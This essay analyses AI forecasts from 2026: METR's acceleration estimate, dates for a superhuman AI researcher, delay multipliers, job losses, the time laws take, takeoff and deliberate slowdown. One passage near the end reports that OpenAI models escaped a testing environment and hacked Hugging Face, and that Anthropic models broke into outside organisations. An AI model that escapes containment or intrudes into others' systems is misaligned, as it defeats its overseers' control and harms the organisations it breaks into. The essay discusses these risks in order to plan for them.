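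If the company runs short of money for compute or can't find enough chips, further gains in AI labour will produce less acceleration than one would expect from METR's 80%. AI arguably still deserves some credit for the added compute, because the company would have had less use for it without faster researchers.

Naam reports in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano also looked at inputs, and found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. He adds that their analysis does not establish how much came from AI, so it weakens METR's attribution but does not refute it.

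### From METR's estimate to a date

Lifland and colleagues calculate that METR's findings imply an AI-driven pace 1.7 times the historical rate. A rough check gives about the same answer. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI adds 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72, to the historical rate of 1, for a pace of 1.72. The same calculation gives 1.24 at the low end of METR's range and 2.6 at the high end.

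In the scenario, AI does not speed up progress this much until five months later, in April 2027, which is 24 months after publication. Anthropic apparently reached this point in 19 months, a delay factor of 0.8. Nine months before that, the authors had listed AI's contribution to research among the measures that were behind schedule.

They then used several methods to estimate when the SAR would arrive.

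| Method | Date for the SAR |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending employees' reports of their own productivity | Mid-2028 |
| AI Futures model, limited to runs with a pace of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

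The agreement is weaker support for the dates than it appears because the methods rely on the same evidence, from METR's investigation and Anthropic's own figures. If that evidence overstates the acceleration, most of the dates will be too early.

The last row carries an additional risk because it depends on METR's estimate being right. It includes only those of the model's possible futures that matched the estimate. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a pace of at least 1.7 by November. Such a surprise can mean that the model was wrong or that the new measurement is too high. Also requiring a pace of 1.2 in May 2026 moved the predicted dates later.

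They published the post quickly because they considered the subject urgent. They warned that it might contain modelling errors but thought these very unlikely to change the main conclusions. They also said they had no strong conclusion about why their model had failed. Others were surprised too, including Greenblatt, who had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

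### Naam's evidence from ordinary research work

Naam bases his case against benchmark forecasts on figures from two companies. OpenAI has published monthly data on how often its AI completes internal tasks of various lengths, and Google DeepMind has published a similar chart for a single period. Naam finds that, at an 80% success rate, AI handles tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. His OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools.

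Forecasters often estimate a model's time horizon from its score on the Epoch index. These estimates are 33 times as long as the real tasks at OpenAI (almost nine hours instead of 16 minutes) and 41 times as long as those at Google. According to Naam, the original scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100.

Part of this gap arises because METR measures the time a generally skilled programmer needs, and an expert in the particular field may be up to ten times as fast. If the full factor of ten applies, only a 3.3-fold gap remains at OpenAI. AI 2027 required such a long time horizon for automated coding partly because of this problem. Kokotajlo's threshold of one year is about 2,000 working hours. Divided by 33, that is roughly 60 hours of real work, so his forecast already allowed for some of the gap.

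Short tasks are also compatible with METR's finding. Anthropic's staff told METR that the acceleration came mainly from AI assisting people and little from fully autonomous work. A researcher who hands over dozens of 16-minute tasks a day could work much faster while still choosing the experiments and combining the results. A SAR would have to do that work too, so Naam's evidence is more relevant to when a SAR will arrive than to the current pace.

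### Converting the gap into time

When a capability grows exponentially, a gap in task length becomes a delay:

delay = doubling time × log₂(gap)

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If each doubling takes four months, AI would handle tasks of a given length in real work 20 months later than the date estimated from benchmarks. A 41-fold gap would add about a month to that delay, and a 100-fold gap would bring it to about 27 months. The 3.3-fold gap that might remain after allowing for expert speed would mean a delay of seven months.

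This assumes that real-task ability doubles as fast as benchmark ability. Naam argues that it doesn't, citing the slow growth inside OpenAI between June and October. The table shows how much a slower rate would delay the date when AI can complete a month of full-time work, about 10,000 minutes, counting from October 2026. The eight-month doubling time is illustrative.

| Starting time horizon | Doubling time | Doublings needed | Date reached |
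|---|---|---|---|
| 528 minutes, from benchmarks | 4 months | 4.2 | March 2028 |
| 16 minutes, from real work | 4 months | 9.3 | November 2029 |
| 16 minutes, from real work | 8 months | 9.3 | December 2032 |

If the doubling times are equal, the delay is a shift, because it stays at 20 months however long the task. If the doubling time for real work is longer, the delay is a stretch, because real work falls further behind the forecast as tasks get longer.

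Four months of data from one company is not enough to establish the slower rate. A single new model can change such a short trend, and researchers may give AI harder tasks as they come to trust it. Naam's measurements still have an advantage over test scores because they come from the work the SAR is supposed to take over. For the SAR to arrive in 2027, the time horizon in real research should soon start growing much faster than it did between June and October.

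### Why a fixed factor fits this forecast badly

In February 2026, a reader of the grading could reasonably have assigned the scenario a delay factor of 1.5. The usual rule of doubling or tripling the wait would have moved full coding automation to October 2028 or July 2030, respectively. Kokotajlo's median that winter was between those dates. By August, his median was almost a year earlier than October 2028, even though most of the wait still lay ahead.

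The earlier lag doesn't rule out the original date. At 75% of the predicted pace, the 15 months from April 2025 to July 2026 covered about 11 months of the scenario. To finish by the end of 2027, the remaining 21 months of the scenario would have to fit into 17 months. That requires about 1.2 times the scenario's pace, which already includes a rapid acceleration. If events matched the scenario's pace from July 2026 on, the takeoff would end around April 2028, a delay factor of 1.1. At a constant 75% of that pace, it would end in November 2028.

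A forecaster who applies a fixed delay factor in effect assumes that the early pace will last. That is more reasonable for robotaxis, where each new city brings more roads to learn and more permits to obtain, than for a technology that may speed up its own development. With such a technology, a small early lag can disappear, but it can also grow if real research improves as slowly as Naam thinks or if AI labour increases faster than the compute available for experiments. The measured pace is more useful than a standard multiplier of two or three, provided forecasters keep measuring it and check it against real work as well as tests.

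So far, the recovery is mostly in what forecasters expect. The superhuman AI researcher (SAR) has not arrived, and the forecasters moved their dates earlier largely because of a report whose best evidence is not public.

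## What a two- or three-fold slip would leave of current AI forecasts

The AI Futures Project's forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If the wait until the end of that year doubled, the date would move to early 2029, and if it tripled, to spring 2030. Even a threefold slip would therefore leave little time to prepare. Other forecasts put advanced AI much later, and the same multipliers can delay those dates by decades.

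### The forecasts and their slipped dates

OpenAI wants to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave that date in a livestream on 28 October 2025, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. In a Forethought essay on broad timelines, the philosopher Toby Ord quotes Dario Amodei as saying in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. Ord's own median is 2038 for AI that doubles the rate of scientific progress and could take over the world if its goals were wrong.

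The table also includes medians from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, as of 26 October 2026. The last two rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Its milestone is AI that can do at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in mainly non-physical occupations, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

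| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast date | Predicted date | Twice the wait | Three times the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | First weakly general AI | October 2026 | September 2027 | July 2028 | May 2029 |
| Amodei | Smarter than almost all humans | January 2025 | End of 2027 | Late 2030 | Late 2033 |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | October 2025 | March 2028 | August 2030 | January 2033 |
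| Metaculus | First general AI | October 2026 | November 2030 | November 2034 | December 2038 |
| Ord | Transformative AI | 2026 | 2038 | 2050 | 2062 |
| Superforecasters | Most non-physical work | 2026 | 2047 | 2068 | 2089 |
| Expert panel | Most non-physical work | 2026 | 2050 | 2074 | 2098 |

A factor of two delays OpenAI's date by 29 months and the expert panel's by 24 years. Applying the same factor to every forecast therefore widens the disagreement between forecasters.

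Multiplying the wait also exaggerates forecasters' changes of mind. In October 2025 the median on the Metaculus question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) was June 2033. By October 2026 it was November 2030, about two and a half years sooner. Someone who doubled the wait both times would have moved their date from early 2041 to late 2034, and someone who tripled it would have moved theirs by almost ten years.

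### Why a median already allows for delay

Half of the probability in a forecast lies after its median, so the forecaster has already considered long delays. Ord describes the forecast Daniel Kokotajlo held earlier in 2026 for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then. His median was 2030, twice as far from 2026 as his most likely year.

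Ord also divides Kokotajlo's forecast by US presidential term: 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for anything later. Doubling the median wait gives 2034, and Kokotajlo already thought there was about a one-in-three chance that AI would take longer than that. Tripling it gives 2038, and he put the chance of a still longer wait at a little under one in four. A reader who doubles his median is therefore treating one of the slower outcomes he allowed for as the expected one.

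The same is true of the Metaculus forecast. The middle 50% of its probability runs from March 2028 to October 2036, which includes the doubled date of November 2034.

Multiplying a median makes sense only if similar forecasters' medians have usually been too early. Todd found that most medians for recent AI capabilities had been too late. The expert panel may be making this mistake again. It expects AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success on METR's tests by 2030, but AI had already reached three hours by April 2026. Getting from three hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings. If each takes seven months, which is slower than the recent pace, AI will reach eight hours in early 2027, about three years before the panel's date. This doesn't show that 2050 is too late a forecast for most non-physical work, because AI has improved faster on tests than in ordinary work.

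The panel's 2050 median also assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which experts gave an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore 40%, rising to 60% by 2065, and the median is around 2057. Tripling the wait until the conditional median puts AGI in 2098, just before the 2100 limit.

### A company target

OpenAI's March 2028 date is a target, so it has no built-in allowance for delay. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* reports that Altman said only that OpenAI thought it "plausible". Todd's rule for company leaders supports a delay factor of up to three, which would make the latest date January 2033. If those leaders are usually no more than a year late, the latest date would be March 2029.

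OpenAI has also described the goal in different ways. In June 2026 Altman and Jakub Pachocki, who leads its research, wrote that by March 2028 AI working alongside people might do "a significant fraction of our research". The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* treats this as a retreat from full autonomy. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) again promised progress towards "an automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes this researcher as a system that could set its own research questions.

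The June version may already be close. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of their own, but high-level planning was still a very small share of what the agents produced. In March 2028, OpenAI could have met the June version on time and still be years from a system that chooses its own questions.

### How fast jobs would go

All of these dates are for capability. To compare them with how fast workers can adjust, we need an estimate of how quickly AI would take over jobs once it could do them. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives a 50% chance by 2034 of AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives a 50% chance that it would be doing half of those jobs within ten years of becoming available, and a 25% chance that this would take less than three.

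Metaculus has a more direct forecast, though from only 28 people. Their median forecast is that 39.7% of the US population covered by the employment statistics will have jobs five years after AGI. The figure was close to 60% in 2025, so about a third of jobs would be gone. The forecasters disagree widely, and the middle half of their forecast runs from 17.7% to 55.6%.

The table converts these estimates into the yearly percentage of jobs lost or taken over. Alexander's figures cover only knowledge work, while the Metaculus figure covers all jobs.

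| Estimate | As forecast, or after a shift | Twofold stretch | Threefold stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of knowledge jobs in three years | 16.7% | 8.3% | 5.6% |
| Half of knowledge jobs in ten years | 5.0% | 2.5% | 1.7% |
| A third of all jobs in five years | 6.8% | 3.4% | 2.3% |

In the ten-year case, a twofold stretch lowers the losses to the retirement rate of about 2.5% of workers a year. In the Metaculus forecast, it takes a threefold stretch to reach that rate, and in the three-year case the losses exceed it even then. A shift leaves every rate in the table at least twice the retirement rate, whether the losses begin in 2034 or 2050.

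If job losses are spread over 15 years, employers can cut posts by not replacing older workers who retire, instead of laying them off. But unless other kinds of work replace those posts, a generation of school leavers and graduates would be left unemployed.

Workers also change jobs long before they retire. US employers reported that about 2% of their employees quit each month in 2025, equivalent to almost a quarter in a year. A firm that stopped hiring could therefore shrink much faster than through retirement alone. But people usually quit because they have found another job, often the same kind at another firm. If AI took over that work everywhere at once, fewer would quit. A high quit rate helps most when one occupation shrinks while others grow, as was the case for young women when telephone exchanges switched to dialling.

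### How long training and laws take

Training and legislation depend more on the starting date, because each takes a set number of years to complete. Four extra years of warning help them equally whether the change that follows is fast or slow.

An American radiologist trains for about nine years after college, so a student who enters medical school in 2027 will qualify in 2036. The Metaculus median for general AI is November 2030. If the wait doubles, general AI will arrive in November 2034, still before she qualifies. If it triples, the date becomes December 2038, when she will have practiced for about two years. She could finish a two-year course before any of these dates, but she would have to guess which jobs will still need people.

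Major laws also take years. The European Commission proposed the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, in January 2012, and regulators could enforce it from May 2018, more than six years later. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the first bans took effect in February 2025, just under four years later, with other duties to follow.

A law proposed in December 2026 that moved at the AI Act's pace would begin to apply in October 2030, two months after OpenAI's doubled date. At the privacy law's pace, it would begin to apply in April 2033, three months after the tripled date. Governments can act more quickly in an emergency, as the US Congress did when it passed its main pandemic relief law in March 2020. But sending people money is easier than writing rules for a technology lawmakers don't yet understand, so support for displaced workers could probably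 come faster than good regulation.

### What AI has done to employment so far

AI's measured effect on employment is still too small to show which of these rates is realistic, largely because AI helps with so little of the work people do.

Second Thoughts cites an August 2024 survey in which 40% of US adults used generative AI. Most used it rarely, so it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours and raised labour productivity by an estimated 0.125 to 0.875%. These figures imply that AI saved about a quarter of the time on the work it assisted.

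If AI also saved a quarter of the time on the 5.7% of work tasks in Todd's figure for the end of 2025, the total saving would be about 1.4% of working time, though this treats a share of tasks as a share of hours. Even if firms had turned all of that saving into job cuts, they would have cut fewer jobs than people retire from in a year. Some occupations could still have lost a much larger share of their jobs, because AI use is concentrated in fields such as programming.

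Economists expect the effects to stay modest for some time. Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop?* summarises a 2026 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, who surveyed 69 economists, 52 specialists in AI or AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents predicted what would happen to the economy if AI progress by 2030 were slow, moderate or rapid. With moderate progress, all the groups expected AI to add only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to growth. Even with rapid progress, only people in the AI industry expected the economy to grow by more than 4% a year.

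Metaculus forecasters are more optimistic about growth. Their median forecast for world economic growth five years after AGI is 7.4% a year. At that rate output doubles in just under ten years, compared with almost 18 years at 4%. Faster growth would give governments more money to support people who lose their jobs, provided they could tax the companies that gained. If AI replaced many workers without raising growth much, governments would find it hard to pay for that support even if the change were slow.

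### Whether later is late enough

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues that even "long" timelines have become short. Before ChatGPT, people with short timelines thought human-level AI might arrive within ten or twenty years, and they wanted to start preparing because preparation could take decades. People with long timelines saw no sign that it would arrive within thirty years. As late as 2016, one writer needed 8,500 words to defend a more than 10% chance of advanced AI by 2036. By those standards, tripling the time left in the Metaculus forecast, which moves the date to 2038, twelve years away, still gives a short timeline.

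Other forecasts have also moved earlier. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that superforecasters in 2022 gave AGI a 25% chance by 2048. The Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters now give it about 40% by 2047, though they use a different definition of AGI.

A commenter on Toner's essay said that timelines had become short mainly among people in technology. When someone asked a room of computational physicists whether AI would soon replace them, they laughed and said "not in our lifetimes". The expert panel's forecast of 2050 is also further off than the ten or twenty years that many people with long timelines now expect. Toner's point works well for the forecasts up to 2038, which justify preparing now even if the wait triples. It is weaker for the panel's forecast, because a threefold slip would move it to 2098, when nearly everyone working today will have retired.

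*AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicts decades of gradual change even if capabilities keep improving. Second Thoughts sets out several of their reasons. Tests often measure the easiest part of a job. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, which rewards recall more than the skills a practising lawyer needs. A tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Organisations also hold a lot of unwritten knowledge, which an AI can't learn by reading.

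If AI spreads slowly, that pace protects workers, and the date when AI becomes capable matters much less. For example, if AI takes over half of knowledge jobs in thirty years, the average is 1.7% a year, which is below the retirement rate even if AI becomes capable exactly when forecast.

AI might spread faster than earlier technologies because it could adapt itself to existing jobs, whereas firms had to reorganise work around those technologies. Lightly regulated firms or countries might also adopt it early and force cautious competitors to follow. If Todd's forecast that AI will help with 12% of work tasks by 2027 refers to the end of that year, the share is doubling about every two years and at that rate would pass half around 2032. Adoption usually slows as it reaches reluctant users, and helping with a task falls far short of replacing a worker, but this pace is still much faster than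 that of earlier general-purpose technologies.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is also partly a recommendation. They want people to keep supervising AI, and they expect businesses to have an incentive to avoid unreliable systems, but they think regulation should strengthen that incentive. A government that did nothing because of their forecast would remove one of the things that make the forecast plausible.

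### Planning for a range of dates

Ord thinks this disagreement is a reason to plan for a wide range of dates. Well-informed people differ by decades, and many are individually uncertain by decades too. His own 80% range runs from three years to a hundred. A single date with a multiplier hides that uncertainty and leaves out what else will have changed by then. He suggests that by 2035 different companies may lead the field, China may have built a strong chip industry in response to export controls, and rising unemployment may have made strict regulation popular.

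Many people treated *AI 2027* as a firm prediction, and he worries that they may dismiss its warnings if 2027 is uneventful. The longer AI takes to arrive, the less influence people who warned about it early may have by then.

Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have an effect, and he gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time. The chance of being too late therefore reduces the book's expected value by only 20%. The same reasoning applies to founding a research field, completing a doctorate or rising to a senior post in government. He thinks people working on AI risk probably take on too few such long projects, while governments do too little to prepare for an early arrival.

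The main argument for concentrating on early dates is that work done now is worth more if AI comes soon, because fewer people will have prepared. Ord accepts that this can outweigh the risk of a long project finishing too late. If there is a 20% chance of early arrival, and an hour of work is worth three times as much in that case, the weights are 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 for early arrival and 0.8 for late arrival, so 43% of the effort should go to the early case. If the work is worth five times as much, the share rises to 56%.

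These shares apply to everyone's work combined. A civil servant who can get a law passed next year should do that, and a student with an unusual talent for research may do more good by finishing a doctorate. Doubling every forecast would lead both to ignore the chance of early arrival, when extra preparation may be most valuable.

### Loss of control and misuse

Retirement and retraining can't protect anyone from an AI that its developers no longer control, or from a person who uses AI to attack a power grid. These risks depend most on how fast AI improves once it can automate research, and on how good the safeguards are by then.

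In Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra argues that people who disagree about AI risk now disagree mainly about how much AI will speed up technological progress. She asks readers to imagine that AI in 2028 can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, and to estimate how many years of progress at the old human pace each calendar year would then bring. People who expect a fast takeoff think superhuman AI would emerge within months and soon create technology that would have taken people centuries. People who expect a slow takeoff think AI must first automate physical work as well, which would still transform the world within years. She suspects that most sceptics expect research to speed up only modestly, if at all.

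If AI produces a hundred years of progress in a year, a country's six-month lead over a rival is worth fifty years of progress at the old pace, which could be enough to defeat the rival's defences. This holds whether the takeoff begins in 2028 or 2034.

The median Metaculus forecast for the time between weakly general AI and superintelligence is 28 months, which a threefold stretch would extend to seven years. But the middle half of the forecast runs from about eight months to almost ten years. Tripling the low end of that range gives 25 months, which is still less than the original median, so the forecasters' uncertainty about takeoff matters more than the delay factor.

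Later arrival reduces these risks only if safeguards improve in the meantime. Suppose general AI is four years away and the safeguards it needs would take six years to develop. If the wait doubles to eight years and safety research continues at its normal speed, the safeguards will be ready two years before the AI. But researchers may need the most advanced models to find out how such models fail. If slower AI progress also halves the speed of that research, the safeguards will take twelve years and arrive four years after the AI.

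OpenAI says it doesn't yet know how to reach fully automated AI research safely and can't assume that safety work will keep pace with capabilities. It also warns that more capable systems can be harder to monitor.

Slow adoption is little protection against misuse. A hospital may wait years for approval to use a new system, but a criminal group needs only one capable model and nobody's approval. Some harm also comes long before general AI. According to Engadget, OpenAI's models escaped a controlled testing environment in 2026 and hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and Anthropic's models broke into outside organisations. When these incidents happened, the median date forecast on Metaculus for general AI was still years away.

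### What deliberate delay would buy

By mid-2026 some of the companies building AI were discussing ways to slow it down. The Decoder reports that in June Anthropic called for the option to pause. A few days later Altman and Pachocki proposed an international body that could slow the most advanced development when necessary, so that safety work and society could keep up. Anthropic later called on the industry to slow down before AI could develop its own successor.

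OpenAI's experience that summer shows how easily a restriction can fail to achieve its aim. On 7 August, it moved work on its Astra model into more secure research environments because the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning (a form of training by trial and reward) on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Reinforcement learning on other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had used about a quarter of the computing power for reinforcement learning before the move, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

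This evidence covers one week at one company, and moving computers to less dangerous models may itself reduce risk. But the evidence suggests that a limit on one model delays that model much more than it delays AI research. The two-week training pause that OpenAI began in July produced some safety work. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the computing power OpenAI used for Astra-class experiments went towards testing safety and security improvements.

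Cotra would support slowing AI if that gave people a year or two to absorb technology from 2100 before facing technology from 2200. That is a short time for workers, only 2.5 to 5% of whom would retire during it. Two years is also only about half the time the AI Act took to reach its first bans. But safety researchers can test a model in weeks, so a year or two could be enough for them to find and fix a serious fault before developers train a successor.

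Whether the extra time also helps workers depends on how governments or companies create it. A pause that ends shifts the change to a later date, and the change could then come faster if companies kept buying chips while they waited. A limit on how much more capable AI can become each year would stretch the change out, leaving more time at every stage for retirement, retraining and legislation. But it would be harder to enforce than a pause, because regulators would have to measure AI progress continuously and agree on what counts as a year's worth.

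Slowing AI would also delay whatever help it can give with safety. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher could work on safety as well as on capabilities, and could help defend critical infrastructure. That is a good reason to direct early systems towards safety research, but a weaker argument against any slowdown, because people would first need to know they could trust the system's work.
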